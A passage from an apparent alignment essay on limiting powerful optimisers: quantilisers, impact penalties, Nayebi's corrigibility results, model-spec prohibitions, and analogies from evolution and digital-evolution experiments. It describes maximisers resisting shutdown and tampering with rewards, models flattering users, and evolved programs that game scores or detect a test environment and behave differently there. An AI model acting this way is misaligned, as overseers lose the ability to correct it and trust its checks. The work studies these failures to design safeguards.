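Elimination has to examine every state, and the number of states grows very quickly with the number of variables. Ten variables with 100 possible values each give 10²⁰ combinations. Researchers therefore train neural networks to estimate which states are safe. A common arrangement is a safety filter, a separate program that replaces a dangerous action with a safe one. Rao and colleagues object that filters usually act only near the boundary of the safe states, which makes behaviour jerky if the main program repeatedly outputs actions that would cross it.

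Their own method learns one estimate of future reward and another of future safety, and uses the second to cap the first, so reward that the system could get only by becoming unsafe doesn't count. They prove that in a world with finitely many states, the learning process settles on policies that stay safe at all times. They report "near-zero" violations in simulated control tasks where neural networks approximated the two estimates, which is a good result but weaker than the theorem's guarantee.

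Massiani and colleagues found that a system keeps further from the boundary when it gets a bonus for varied behaviour, a method called entropy regularisation. Fewer actions are safe near a cliff, so the system has less variety available there and tends to keep away. In a small grid world with a fenced cliff, a larger bonus moved the most likely path further from the edge. This path took longer, but the system coped better with random errors in its movements.

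The kernel is a useful idea for alignment because a world can be acceptable now even when failure is already unavoidable, like a car that hasn't hit the wall but can no longer stop in time. If people are supposed to do the steering, a world in which they can no longer correct a powerful AI may already be outside the kernel, even though everyone is alive and comfortable, depending on what the AI would do next. Nobody can compute the kernel for this case as they can for the car, because we lack the necessary definition of failure and model of where every action leads.

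### Quantilisers

A quantiliser relies on the assumption that ordinary behaviour is mostly safe, and doesn't need a definition of failure. Jessica Taylor proposed the idea in a paper that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) announced in *New paper* (2015). The announcement gives the example of an AI system that is told to make money on the stock market and pursues the highest expected profit, regardless of whether it causes a crash.

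Taylor's agent starts from a base distribution, which says how likely each action would be under ordinary behaviour, such as that of human traders. It ranks the actions by its objective, keeps the best fraction q, and picks one of those at random in proportion to its ordinary probability. No action can become more than 1/q times as likely as before, so for any kind of harm:

expected cost under the quantiliser ≤ (1 ÷ q) × expected cost under ordinary behaviour

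Suppose that one in 10,000 decisions by ordinary traders causes a crash, and that q is 0.01. We can picture 10,000 equally common actions, one of which is disastrous. The quantiliser keeps the 100 that score highest. At worst, the disastrous action is among them, and the agent picks it with a probability of 1 in 100. A maximiser would pick that action every time if it scored highest of all. The bound also covers harms that nobody thought of.

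The essay *When to use quantilization* explains that no strategy can offer the same guarantee if it makes any action more than 1/q times as likely as usual, because the hidden cost might lie entirely on that action. Among strategies that respect this cap, the quantiliser gets the highest expected score, because it gives the best actions as much probability as the cap allows. The essay adds that a more familiar compromise, subtracting a penalty for unusual actions from the score and then taking the single best action, doesn't give this guarantee, because the agent can still choose an action whose hidden cost is unlimited.

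How much protection the guarantee gives depends on the base distribution. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) includes quantilisers among the decision rules it analyses, but gives them a uniform base distribution, in which every option is equally likely. With that distribution, a quantiliser set to 1 per cent chooses from the best 1 per cent of all possible options, which is very different from choosing from the best 1 per cent of what careful people do.

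The cap also limits the probability of good outcomes. If ordinary researchers would find a cure once in a million attempts, a quantiliser with q = 0.01 will find one at most once in 10,000. By Yudkowsky's measure, this quantiliser exerts at least 6.6 bits of optimisation compared with ordinary behaviour, which is modest.

Taylor's setting also assumes that the objective may omit harms but not benefits. *When to use quantilization* shows that if the omitted effects could be unlimited in both directions, only exact imitation of ordinary behaviour keeps a guarantee. Ordinary actions might have enormous hidden benefits that offset their hidden harms, and a quantiliser could keep the harms and lose the benefits. The essay treats this two-sided case as the right model for a fully autonomous, general-purpose agent, and leaves open whether a quantiliser would suit narrower tasks.

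The bound also weakens when an agent quantilises many decisions separately, because the factors can multiply. With q = 0.01, two decisions can make a pair of actions 100 × 100 = 10,000 times as likely as it is among ordinary traders, so a disastrous pair that they produce once in 10,000 times could become certain. For example, an agent might buy or sell one share a minute while another computer records each purchase as 0 and each sale as 1, then runs the record as a program after a million trades. Each trade would look normal, but together they could encode a dangerous AI.

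Quantilising whole plans avoids the multiplication, since the factor of 100 covers the whole plan. But the agent gains very little at each step, because spreading that factor evenly over 100 decisions amounts to choosing from about the best 95 per cent of ordinary actions each time. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* gives an efficient algorithm for sequential decisions, which treats the hidden cost as an unknown penalty added at each step. This suits harms that each step adds to separately, but not harms like the coded trades, which come only from a particular combination of steps.

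### Impact penalties and ranked objectives

In *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, Armstrong and Levinstein (2017) looked for a general definition of "low impact". They wanted to keep even a powerful AI with a dangerous goal from changing the world much, without having to list everything it must leave unchanged.

Attainable utility preservation is a more recent measure of impact. It uses a set of auxiliary objectives, which have nothing to do with the task, and penalises an action for changing how well the agent could do on them. In Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, the penalty for a single step is:

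impact = average over the auxiliary objectives of | expected score after doing nothing − expected score after the action |

Suppose a cleaning robot has four auxiliary objectives, each scored from 0 to 1: a working off switch, a working power supply, a clear corridor and an intact vase. An action certain to break the vase and change nothing else has an impact of 0.25. So does an action that mends a broken vase, because the formula measures only the size of the change. Damage that affects none of the four objectives has an impact of zero. Nayebi's proofs require the auxiliary objectives to be varied but don't depend on which ones are chosen. In practice, though, the choice determines what the penalty protects.

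With an impact penalty, the designer must still decide how much impact a given gain on the task is worth. Ranked objectives, also called lexicographic objectives, remove that decision. The option that does better on the first objective wins, and the second objective only breaks ties.

Nayebi uses a ranking to make an agent corrigible, meaning that it lets people correct it, change it or shut it down. This addresses the maximiser's incentive to prevent anyone from replacing its objective. Nayebi first proves that a maximiser with a single reward can't meet the usual criteria for corrigibility across a broad class of situations. In these situations, a maximiser has good reason to avoid shutdown, because shutdown yields no further reward while some catastrophic states still yield a positive reward. It also has good reason to tamper with its reward signal, because tampering yields more reward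 than any honest work.

The positive result begins with a one-round game in which an assistant can wait for a person's decision, shut itself down, or act at once, which disables its off switch. Its five objectives, in order of priority, are waiting for the person, keeping the off switch working, telling the truth, having little impact, and doing the task. Nayebi combines them into a weighted sum, with the weights far enough apart to preserve that order.

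For example, weights of 73, 43, 42, 41 and 1 satisfy the conditions if the task reward always lies between −10 and 10 and any irreversible action incurs at least half the maximum impact penalty. Waiting scores +1 on the first objective and acting at once scores −1, so acting at once loses 2 × 73 = 146 points. In the proof, acting at once gains at most 84 points on truthfulness, 41 on impact and 20 on the task, a total of 145, so the assistant waits. If the task reward could range from −11 to 11, the possible gain would be 147 and the proof would no longer apply to these weights.

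Trained systems would only approximate these scores. Nayebi proves that the probability of failure in the one-round game is at most a fixed multiple of the errors in scoring and planning. But the theorem uses the largest scoring error over every possible history, which testing can't establish because it could miss a thin spike like Cross and colleagues'.

Nayebi also extends the guarantee to many steps and to agents that create successors, again with a bound on the probability of failure. The guarantee doesn't cover an agent that an attacker may have modified. No general procedure can decide whether such an agent will ever break the rules, because that procedure would also solve the halting problem of deciding whether any given program eventually stops, which is provably impossible. But an efficient check is possible over a fixed number of steps.

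A corrigible agent can still do harm. Nayebi proves that corrigibility and benefit to people are independent in general. Nayebi also proves that the five objectives produce a net benefit if shutdown is harmless on average and the person uses the shutdown switch whenever acting looks worse than stopping, given the information they have. In Marklund and colleagues' electricity grid example, an operator who sees only the falling number of power cuts has no reason to use the switch.

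### Written prohibitions

Companies that deploy language models also write limits in ordinary language. The October 2025 version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), a document on how the company's models should behave, contains "red-line principles". One is that nobody should ever use the models to facilitate critical and high-severity harms such as acts of violence. Some red lines apply to the company itself. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes a commitment never to use system messages, the instructions that a model receives before a conversation starts, to intentionally make ChatGPT less objective. Such a commitment restricts OpenAI's conduct but doesn't limit what the model would do if it had the chance.

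The AI company Anthropic has a similar document, called a constitution, for its Claude models. Anthropic's *Claude new constitution* says the constitution contains a list of "hard constraints", including that Claude should never provide significant help with a bioweapons attack. The version published in January 2026 also required Claude not to "kill or disempower" humanity, according to Semafor's *Anthropic vows to protect humanity with AI ‘constitution’* (2026).

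Most of the constitution is less rigid. According to The Decoder, Anthropic's reason is that mechanically following specific rules is not enough in an unfamiliar situation, where a model has to apply broad principles. The legal scholar Yuval Shany notes that the document also ranks priorities (University of Oxford, *Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article*). So it combines prohibitions with something like an ordered list of objectives, and leaves the rest to the model's judgement.

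These prohibitions are written as constraints, but their effect on the model depends on training. The version of Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* online in late November 2026 says that the document directly shapes Claude's behaviour, but that the behaviour "might not always reflect the constitution's ideals". It applies to the general-access models, and some specialised ones don't fully fit it. Training a model on a prohibition makes the forbidden behaviour less likely, whereas deleting a street from a map makes a route impossible. The developer has to test the model to find out how much less likely the behaviour has become.

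### The boundary-trading objection

Sarma (2026), in *Agency and Architectural Limits*, argues that language models trained with human feedback can't keep to a limit of this kind. The training method maximises a single score, so it has to combine accuracy, politeness, safety and everything else into that score. If accuracy contributes 100 points, the system will sacrifice it whenever doing so brings 101 points of user satisfaction. Sarma calls this boundary trading, and sees it in models that agree with users' false statements to please them.

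Sarma thinks that a genuine limit would have to stop the calculation from outside it, as a pilot takes over from an autopilot whose instruments contradict one another. On this view, none of the usual remedies provides such a limit. Refusal training only lowers the score of harmful answers, and a cleverly worded request can raise it again. A filter controls the system from outside, so the system itself still has no limit. Ranking objectives still trades one against another, through the rule for when to stop improving the first and move on to the second.

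The example with 101 points works only if satisfaction can contribute that many. If it could contribute at most 50, the system would never give up accuracy for it. Massiani and colleagues' penalties and Nayebi's weights both rely on a cap like this, and both produce a single score that a system can maximise without breaking the limit. Sarma's argument about ranked objectives also fails when the first objective has a maximum that the system can reach. Nayebi's assistant gets the maximum score for waiting, and then pursues the task without lowering that score.

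Sarma's objection to filters is about whether a system is an agent governed by norms. Sarma grants that people can configure AI systems to follow rules, so someone who only wants acceptable outcomes can still be satisfied with a filter that works. Sarma's more practical point is that no finite list of rules covers every new situation, so a filter that works now may miss something later.

Sarma also assumes that maximising a score determines everything the system does. That describes training better than use, because a released model normally isn't calculating a reward as it writes, so the objection is more convincing as a warning about training. A developer who teaches a prohibition through rewards doesn't know how large the competing rewards were, or whether the penalty exceeded them in situations that training never covered. The theorems about penalties assume the designer has settled both.

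Massiani and colleagues prove that when training also rewards varied behaviour, no finite penalty enforces the constraint exactly, because forbidden actions keep some probability. With two actions, a weight of 1 on the bonus for variety and a forbidden action worth 10 points less than the permitted one, the system chooses the forbidden action about once in 22,000 times. A larger penalty makes this rarer. The designer can remove the remaining violations by having the system always take its most likely action, which matches the constrained solution once the penalty is large enough.

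### Specifying the limits, and what they cost

Someone also has to say what the limits are, and some are much easier to state than others. In *SAHOO*, Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026) had a small language model revise its own answers for up to 20 rounds while a program checked them against a set of limits. The model did 63 tasks each in coding, mathematics and truthfulness. The coding limits covered things like valid syntax and banned software libraries, which a program can check mechanically, but code can pass such checks without doing what its user wanted. The checks recorded no violations in coding or mathematics and 170 in truthfulness, where the limits covered fabrication and overconfidence.

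Limits on a powerful AI look more like the truthfulness rules. "Do not disempower humanity" is easy to state, but nobody knows how to write a program that checks it. People may still be able to prevent disaster without defining it. Checking whether an off switch works is much simpler than judging whether the future is good, and a quantiliser needs only examples of ordinary behaviour. Nayebi recommends a small set of safety values for a related reason, citing earlier work in which alignment became intractable as the number of objectives grew. These substitutes are easier to specify because they leave a lot out, so an agent could keep its off switch working while causing harm that nobody notices.

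Limits can also reduce performance. The careful car arrives later, and the quantiliser passes up most of the best actions it can find. A developer who accepts these limits may lose customers to one who does not, so a method that works for a single system could still fail in a competitive market. How serious this is depends on the limit and the task. A constraint that removes only disastrous options does not reduce performance when the best option is safe, and for some jobs it is enough for a system to do slightly better than a person.

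## What the history of life shows about selection without a set limit

Nobody gave natural selection a penalty, a ranked list of objectives or an off switch. In the expansion argument, the history of life is evidence that a powerful optimiser without these controls spreads wherever it can and changes the places it reaches. Biologists have measured much of this history, and it supports some parts of the argument better than others.

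### Where life can and cannot live

Temperatures at the Earth's surface range from −98.6°C in East Antarctica to 495°C at hydrothermal vents, openings in the deep sea floor that release water heated by volcanic activity. According to *Living at the Extremes*, researchers have found active microbes at temperatures from −20°C, in Siberian permafrost, to 122°C. That is about a quarter of the full range, but it covers the temperatures found across most of the planet's surface. The highest surface temperature on record away from volcanic heat is about 71°C, in Iran's Lut Desert.

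Life needs liquid water, which exists at 122°C only under pressure. *Biotechnological Potential of Extremophiles* explains that organisms that grow above 100°C must therefore withstand high pressure as well as heat. Both occur in the deep sea.

The known upper temperature limit for life has risen several times in the past 50 years as researchers found new microbes, but it can't rise much further. DNA falls apart in wet conditions above about 150°C, according to *The Adaptability of Life on Earth and the Diversity of Planetary Habitats*. The physical properties of water set the lower limit. Microbes that live in extreme heat have much the same biochemistry as people, with many small modifications (*Prediction of the Maximum Temperature for Life* reviews the evidence). Selection has adjusted this chemistry a great deal without replacing it, so life has spread almost everywhere that chemistry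 can work.

### How microbes changed the atmosphere

The early Earth's air contained almost no free oxygen. Then the ancestors of today's cyanobacteria (bacteria that live by photosynthesis) began to split water molecules for energy and release oxygen as waste. About 2.45 billion years ago, in what geologists call the Great Oxidation Event, oxygen rose from a few parts per million or less to roughly 1 per cent of the atmosphere, according to *The hard steps model and whole Earth-system transitions*. Some estimates of the rise are several times lower. Oxygen makes up 21 per cent of the atmosphere today.

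Ice spread close to the equator at about the same time, probably because oxygen reacted with methane, a greenhouse gas that had kept the planet warm. Many researchers also think the oxygen killed a large share of the organisms then alive by damaging the insides of cells that had no defence against it (*Early‐Branching Cyanobacteria Grow Faster and Upregulate Superoxide Dismutase Activity* cites several of these researchers).

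The Great Oxidation happened long after the photosynthesis that caused it had evolved. Rocks preserve signs of brief rises in oxygen from as early as 2.9 billion years ago, and *An early origin of oxygenic photosynthesis delays the Great Oxidation* (Horne, Goldblatt and Kump, 2025) puts the possible origin of the process as far back as 3.5 billion years ago. For hundreds of millions of years, other chemicals used up the oxygen almost as fast as microbes made it. Anyone measuring only the air during that time would have seen little sign that oxygen would later build up.

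Oxygenation is good evidence that an optimiser can transform a planet without aiming to. Selection favoured cells that could get energy from sunlight and water, and the oxygen they released as a by-product changed the air. In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, a machine runs down whatever its objective omits because doing so frees resources, whereas the microbes gained nothing from filling the air with oxygen. Whether the change was acceptable also depends on whose acceptance counts, since oxygen was a disaster for many organisms of the time but animals later depended on it.

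### The cichlids of Lake Victoria

Lake Victoria in East Africa dried out completely during the last ice age and began to refill about 17,000 years ago. It now has at least 500 species of cichlid, a family of freshwater fish, that evolved there in the past 15,000 years and live nowhere else, according to *Ancient hybridization fuels rapid cichlid fish adaptive radiations*. Different species eat algae, plankton, snails, fish, or the eggs and young of fish. This is extremely fast even for an adaptive radiation. The tree finches of the Galápagos, a few species with different beaks, took up to 100,000 years to diversify (*A supergene and genomic mosaicism are associated with phenotypic evolution*).

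*A continuous fish fossil record reveals key insights into adaptive radiation* (Ngoepe, Muschick and colleagues, 2023) examines why one group of cichlids, the haplochromines, diversified so much in Lake Victoria when other fish did not. The team recovered 7,623 teeth, which fish shed throughout their lives, from the mud at four sites between the shallows and the deepest part of the lake. The teeth show that all the major groups of fish were present as soon as the lake began to form, and that relatives of the carp were the most common for several thousand years. This doesn't support the theory that the haplochromines diversified because they arrived first and took over the resources. When deep, open water appeared, the other groups kept to the shallows as the shoreline moved, and only the haplochromines settled in the new habitat and stayed.

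*Fossil evidence for trait diversification in an adaptive radiation* (Ngoepe, Mwaiko and colleagues, 2025) compares the shapes of the fossil teeth with those of living fish. The oldest teeth look like those of an unspecialised cichlid that still lives in swamps around the lake. Most of the roughly 20 feeding types in the lake today had appeared within about 3,000 years. The generalists are still common alongside the specialists.

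Theory predicts that diversification slows down as niches fill. The variety of tooth shapes fell after about 13,500 years ago, but this is weak evidence for the theory because by then most of the sampling sites were under deep water, where fewer feeding types live. Ngoepe and colleagues accept that variety in the lake as a whole may not have declined.

The haplochromines also started with unusual genetic variety, because their ancestors included hybrids of lineages that had been separate for millions of years. Catfish and relatives of the carp lived in the same lake for the same length of time, also without a set limit, and produced nothing comparable. The absence of a limit therefore can't explain why only the haplochromines spread so widely, and the explanation has to include what they were able to do.

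### Species that people have moved

Oceans, mountains and deserts kept many species apart until people began carrying them across. Seebens, Meyerson and colleagues (2025), in *Biological invasions*, count 37,591 established alien species, meaning species that people have moved outside their native range, where they now maintain wild populations. A newer dataset lists 39,700 alien species, subspecies and hybrids in 289 regions (Gómez-Suárez, Laeseke and Seebens (2025), in *A global dataset of native and alien distributions of alien species*). The newer dataset draws on more sources, so its higher total doesn't show how many species spread in the meantime.

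Alien species have reached every part of the world, including Antarctica, and the number of these species is rising in every region. Seebens and colleagues treat their totals as minimums, since records are poor for microbes and for much of Africa and Central Asia. Removing a single barrier sometimes has an obvious effect. After the Suez Canal opened in 1869, the number of alien fish and crustaceans rose especially fast in North Africa, and marine species are still arriving through the canal.

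Most species that spread have done no recorded harm, but a minority have done a great deal. According to *Invasive alien species data on trends and impacts*, a factsheet from IPBES, the intergovernmental panel on biodiversity, more than 3,500 of the established species, roughly one in ten, have documented harmful effects. Invasive species contributed to 60 per cent of recorded extinctions of animals and plants, and were the only known cause of 16 per cent. The totals leave out species that people moved but that failed to establish themselves, so they can't be used to work out how often an introduction leads to spread.

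People can sometimes impose limits late. New arrivals of non-native mammals peaked around 1950, and Seebens and colleagues partly credit stricter trade rules and some successful eradications. Mammals are also large and easy to notice, and there are few species of them. The rate of new arrivals has kept rising for insects and other small organisms, which are much harder to detect.

### The human share of mammal life

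People make up 36 per cent of the world's mammals by weight, their livestock and pets 59 per cent, and all wild mammals, including whales, 5 per cent. These figures come from Our World in Data's *Almost all of the world’s mammal biomass is humans and livestock* (2025), which puts the uncertainty in the wild share at a few percentage points.

The change has been quick. Greenspoon and colleagues (2025), in *The global biomass of mammals since 1850*, estimate that wild mammals weighed about 200 million tonnes in the 1850s, roughly the same as people and their domesticated animals combined. People and their animals now weigh about 1,100 million tonnes, and the total weight of wild mammals has fallen by more than half. The Weizmann Institute of Science's account of the same research, *Humanity Rises as Wildlife Recedes* (2025), gives the fall as about 70 per cent. The 1850s estimates for wild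 mammals rely on limited data.

People took over the share of wild animals and also increased the total weight of land mammals. That total was about 120 million tonnes 100,000 years ago and 250 million in 1850, and it has more than quadrupled since 1850. Our World in Data attributes the growth to extra energy from fossil fuels, synthetic fertiliser and more productive crops, and to land clearing. Most of the weight now belongs to a few species, and cattle alone account for 38 per cent.

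Human expansion and the decline of wild mammals are the closest parallel in the history of life to what people fear from a powerful AI. Whalers wanted whale products and farmers wanted pasture, and wild mammals declined although that was hardly anyone's goal. But the expansion isn't a clear case of natural selection spreading, because human biomass has grown by about 700 per cent since 1850, in far too few generations for genetic change to account for the growth. Boudry and Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine*, attribute human dominance to intelligence, especially collective intelligence. On that view, intelligent agents produced by selection caused the most dramatic expansion in the record. The expansion therefore supports a warning about capable agents more directly than a warning about optimisers in general.

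### The limits that selection worked under

Organisms have always faced trade-offs as well as cold, hunger and distance. An animal that uses energy to grow larger can't use the same energy to produce young. Selection also doesn't act on future benefits, so it can't take a lineage through a series of useless forms to reach a better one.

Competitors impose limits too. *Rastrineobola argentea*, a small native fish of the carp group, became more common in Lake Victoria in the 1980s, when the plankton-eating cichlids that shared its habitat declined. Some researchers think competition from the cichlids had kept its numbers down.

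Most species that have ever lived are extinct, and rapid success has not protected the survivors. By the 1980s, about 200 of Lake Victoria's cichlid species, some 40 per cent, had disappeared. Many people blamed the Nile perch, a large predator introduced in the 1950s. In *Testing alternative hypotheses for the decline of cichlid fish in Lake Victoria*, Ngoepe, Merz and colleagues (2024) examined 635 teeth from two cores covering about 200 years. Near the shore, the smaller cichlids, called haplochromines, began to decline around 1954, almost three decades before the perch became common there. Ngoepe and colleagues think that nutrient pollution started the decline and that the perch may have made it worse later. Their explanation fits the shore better than the deeper site, where the decline began in the early 1800s, about a century before the pollution became measurable. The teeth identify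 only broad groups of fish, so they can't show when particular species vanished.

Biologists disagree most about limits that come from the way embryos grow. Stephen Jay Gould and Richard Lewontin (1979) criticised colleagues who treated almost every trait as an adaptation. They complained that when evidence refuted one adaptive explanation, these colleagues proposed another instead of questioning whether the trait was an adaptation at all. The standard definition of a developmental constraint, from John Maynard Smith and colleagues (1985), is a bias in the variants that an organism's development can produce, or a limit on how much they can vary, caused by how the developmental system is built and works.

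Amundson (1994) argues in *Two Concepts of Constraint* that the two sides of this dispute mean different things by "constraint". To many researchers who study adaptation, it means whatever keeps an organism from reaching the best design. For example, they might calculate how a bird should feed to gain the most energy, then find a bird that keeps choosing poor food when rich food is available. If the bird cannot see the difference, they add its eyesight to the list of limits and count its behaviour as optimal again. On this view, nobody can discover a constraint without first working out the best design.

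Developmental biologists want to explain why organisms have the forms they do, whether or not those forms are useful. Pere Alberch proposed a thought experiment in 1982. Suppose we plot animals by two body measurements and they form clusters with gaps between them, either because selection removed the forms in the gaps or because embryos can't produce them. To find out which, we could let the animals in one cluster breed at random for many generations, with as little competition and as many mutations as possible. The gaps would fill up if selection had made them. Alberch expected most to stay empty, which would mean that development had made them.

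Amundson points out that a limit on form isn't always a limit on adaptation, because a shape that embryos can't produce might have been useless anyway.

This dispute affects how powerful an optimiser we take selection to be. Suppose biologists can imagine 1,024 forms of an animal and only one survives in nature. By Yudkowsky's measure, selection appears to have exerted 10 bits of optimisation. If embryos could produce only 16 of those forms, selection exerted 4 bits and development accounts for the other 6. The adaptationists' method also has a weakness similar to that of calling any outcome the "target" of the process that led to it, because a researcher who may add limits freely can show almost any behaviour to be optimal.

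An AI system would also need energy and materials, but it would not have to grow from an embryo or keep the same biochemistry. Boudry and Friederich observe that engineers can replace whole designs at once, whereas selection mostly works through small variations. Life spread despite restrictions that an AI might not share, so its history may understate how far an AI could go, though we cannot tell from that history by how much.

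Alignment needs constraints that keep outcomes acceptable, and none of these natural limits does that. Life can't survive in molten rock because DNA breaks down at 150°C, but nothing stopped oxygen from building up in the atmosphere and poisoning microbes.

### Many lineages and a single objective

The expansion argument can give a misleading picture of what an unlimited AI would produce, because life spread by becoming diverse. A snail-crushing cichlid did well where there were snails, an algae grazer did well on rocks, and neither way of living was best throughout the lake. Selection has no single ranking of all possible worlds. An organism's success depends on where it lives and what its neighbours are doing, and when a niche is crowded, organisms that can live another way have an opening.

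An optimiser with one fixed objective ranks all possible worlds, and Cross and colleagues find that a very strong one almost certainly ends up at or near the top of its ranking. Boudry and Friederich summarise a separate argument, instrumental convergence, that staying in operation and gathering resources would help an AI achieve any of a wide variety of goals. If that is right, an AI might spread as widely as life has, but use everything it found for the same purpose.

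The objective determines how uniform the result would be. Suppose an AI has 100 units of resources and can make two things, A and B. If its objective is A + 0.9B, it scores 100 by making only A and 95 by splitting the resources equally, so it makes only A. If its objective is √A + √B, it scores 10 by making only A and about 14.1 by splitting the resources equally, so it makes both. A strong optimiser could in principle aim for a highly varied world, but variety would survive only if the objective rewarded it or the AI found it useful.

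Human expansion has features of both patterns. Billions of people with different aims are not a single optimiser, but they have similar needs and meet them with the same few domesticated animals in very different habitats. This has increased total biomass and reduced wild variety, which is closer to what people predict from a single optimiser than to the history of the cichlids.

Life consists of many lineages, which matters for safety because they can check one another, and some may survive a change that destroys the rest. A single AI with no serious competitors would face no such check. The history of life would be a better guide if many AI systems with different objectives competed, though not a very comforting one, since competition among lineages has never protected any particular species.

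The expansion argument still supports the claim that an unsupervised optimiser can spread across a planet and make it unlivable for others, without intending to harm them and after a long period in which little seems to change. The record does not support the stronger claim that any optimiser will do this unless someone stops it. Most of the fish in Lake Victoria never left the shallows, and most alien species have no recorded victims. Anyone applying the argument to a particular AI therefore needs a separate reason to think that it would be more like the haplochromines, or like people, than like the catfish.

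### What the record of one planet can show

Some events in this history happened many times, so biologists can compare them to learn which conditions make spreading more likely. For example, haplochromine cichlids diversified in several lakes, including Edward, Albert and Kivu, and people have moved tens of thousands of species to new places. These cases are less independent than they look, because the cichlids in these lakes are close relatives and people chose many of the species they moved.

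The rise of oxygen and the appearance of a species with advanced technology each happened once, as far as anyone knows. Earth is also a biased sample, because people could only have evolved on a planet where life lasted long enough to produce them. Under the hard-steps model, the subject of *The hard steps model and whole Earth-system transitions*, intelligent life depends on several steps so unlikely that few planets complete them all. People would find themselves on a planet that life had taken over whether this happens on half the planets where life starts or on one in a billion. Earth's history shows that such a takeover can happen, but nobody can use it to estimate how often.

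## Experiments with evolving and selectively bred populations

Researchers can rerun evolution in small populations with one condition changed, which they can't do with the whole history of life. They choose the environment, and sometimes which individuals reproduce, and record the results. With bacteria and computer programs, they can follow thousands of generations. Breeders of foxes and poultry have had far fewer generations, but they were selecting for a target, so researchers can compare the results with that target.

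### Bacteria in flasks

On 24 February 1988, the biologist Richard Lenski set up 12 populations of the bacterium *Escherichia coli* in identical surroundings, with a limited supply of the sugar glucose as food. Every day since then, apart from interruptions, researchers have moved 1 per cent of each population to fresh medium, where the cells multiply until the glucose runs out. Each population grows a hundredfold a day, which takes about 6.7 generations. *From Here to Eternity* (Fox and Lenski, 2015) reports that the team freezes a sample of each population every 500 generations. Frozen cells revive when they thaw, so researchers can make a population compete against its own ancestors.

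Lenski doesn't choose which bacteria reproduce. His populations were still adapting after 61,500 generations. According to *Microbial Experimental Evolution*, a biologist twenty years ago might have expected populations in such simple surroundings to reach the best possible fitness within a few thousand generations.

Fitness here means success in competition. *The stagnation paradox* notes that a fitter strain doesn't necessarily grow faster than its ancestor when the two are grown in separate flasks. In one such comparison, the evolved populations produced fewer but larger cells than the ancestor. Selection had made the bacteria better at displacing their neighbours, which doesn't necessarily make the whole population more productive.

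The medium also contains citrate, which the experimenters included for its chemical effects, not as food. Leiby, Harcombe and Marx (2012) report in *Multiple long-term, experimentally-evolved populations of Escherichia coli acquire dependence upon citrate* that after 31,000 generations, or roughly 13 years, one of the 12 lineages gained the ability to live on citrate. Three others had come to need it to grow at their best on glucose, because it helps them obtain iron. Anyone who had stopped the experiment at 30,000 generations would have had good reason to think these bacteria couldn't use citrate as food.

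Rainey and Travisano (1998), in *Adaptive radiation in a heterogeneous environment*, grew the bacterium *Pseudomonas fluorescens* in broth, leaving some flasks still and shaking others. In the still flasks, the original smooth type lived in the broth and a type called the wrinkly spreader formed a mat on the surface. Later work showed that a third, "fuzzy" type, first thought to live near the bottom, forms rafts at the surface that repeatedly collapse and sink (reviewed in *Experimental evolution in biofilm populations*). In the shaken flasks, the population remained a single type, and populations that had already diversified lost their variety when shaken.

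This is strong evidence that niches matter, because the bacteria had the same ancestor and the same food. The bacteria create some of those niches themselves. *New Insights into the Effects of Several Environmental Parameters* explains that the first colonists create an oxygen gradient in still broth, and that new types appear within 3 to 10 days. Shaking eliminated the place where forming a mat was useful, so nobody had to find the wrinkly spreaders and remove them from the shaken flasks. This kind of limit doesn't need a list of forbidden types, but the experimenter has to know which feature of the surroundings to change.

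The effect of a change can also be hard to predict. Kassen, Llewellyn and Rainey (2004), in *Ecological constraints on diversification in a model adaptive radiation*, found that diversity peaked at intermediate levels of both food supply and disturbance, so more disturbance could either increase or reduce it. The effect of competitors also varies. *Co‐Existence Slows Diversification in Experimental Populations of E. coli and P. fluorescens* cites one study in which natural microbial communities limited diversification by filling niches, and another in which competition between closely related strains promoted it.

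### Programs that met the measure in unintended ways

Researchers who evolve computer programs usually set a target by writing a fitness function, which gives each program a score. The computer copies the high scorers with random changes and repeats the process. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects 32 first-hand accounts of results that surprised the people running such experiments.

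In one experiment, Peter Krcah bred simulated creatures made of blocks to jump as high as possible. He first scored them by the greatest height their centre of gravity reached. Most runs produced creatures about 15 centimetres tall that jumped about 7 centimetres, but a few produced a tall tower that scored well by standing still. Krcah then changed the score to the height reached by the block that had started lowest. The new winners had a few heavy blocks on top of a long pole. Instead of jumping, they kicked the foot of the pole off the ground and toppled head first, which swung the foot high into the air. Their scores were nearly ten times better.

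A program called GenProg repairs faulty software by altering it at random and favouring versions that pass more tests. Researchers used it on a faulty sorting program, with tests that checked whether the output was in order. GenProg produced a version that always returned an empty list, which passed because it contained no numbers out of order. In another experiment, the score depended on how closely the output matched correct answers stored in files. One version deleted the files, and the scoring program then gave full marks to that version and all the others.

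Robert Feldt tried to evolve control software that would brake aircraft smoothly as they landed on a carrier. The score penalised strain on the aircraft and pilot. Almost at once, evolution produced near-perfect scores, even for heavy bombers. The software was braking so violently that the force became too large a number for the simulator to store, and the simulator sometimes recorded it as zero, which meant no penalty for strain.

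Charles Ofria's experiment comes closest to an attempt to limit selection itself. He wanted to stop self-copying digital organisms from evolving to copy themselves faster. Whenever a mutation occurred, the system paused, measured the mutant's copying rate in a separate test environment, and deleted the mutant if it was faster than its parent. Copying rates stayed level for a while and then began to rise. Ofria discovered that the test environment always supplied the same inputs. The organisms had evolved to stop copying when they received those inputs, so they passed the test and copied quickly everywhere else.

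Ofria then gave the test the same random inputs as the normal environment, which helped but didn't solve the problem. Organisms evolved that only sometimes did the tasks that sped up their copying. One that did a task half the time had an even chance of passing the test, and if it passed, it could still benefit from the task afterwards. Ofria succeeded only when he replaced the separate test with a system that tracked copying rates down each line of descent and removed any organism that would have copied itself faster than its ancestors.

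These stories can't show how often such failures happen, because Lehman and colleagues chose them from 90 submissions as a "greatest hits" collection. The group does say that the most common surprise in the field is probably a gap between what researchers meant to select and what they selected. Most of the stories end well, with the researchers correcting the score and getting a program that does what they wanted. An exception is William Punch's work with physicists to find low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms. The first solution put every atom at the same point in space. After the physicists corrected their model, the next solution broke a different physical law, and they gave up.

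Lehman (2019), in *Evolutionary Computation and AI Safety*, points out that simulated worlds usually contain only what the task requires. A simulated robot can't knock over a vase if there are no vases. Researchers can also revise a badly chosen score many times and lose only time and computing power. Neither condition holds for a system working among people, so researchers' usual success in fixing the score in simulation is weak evidence of how easily people could correct one there.

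### A threshold in place of a score

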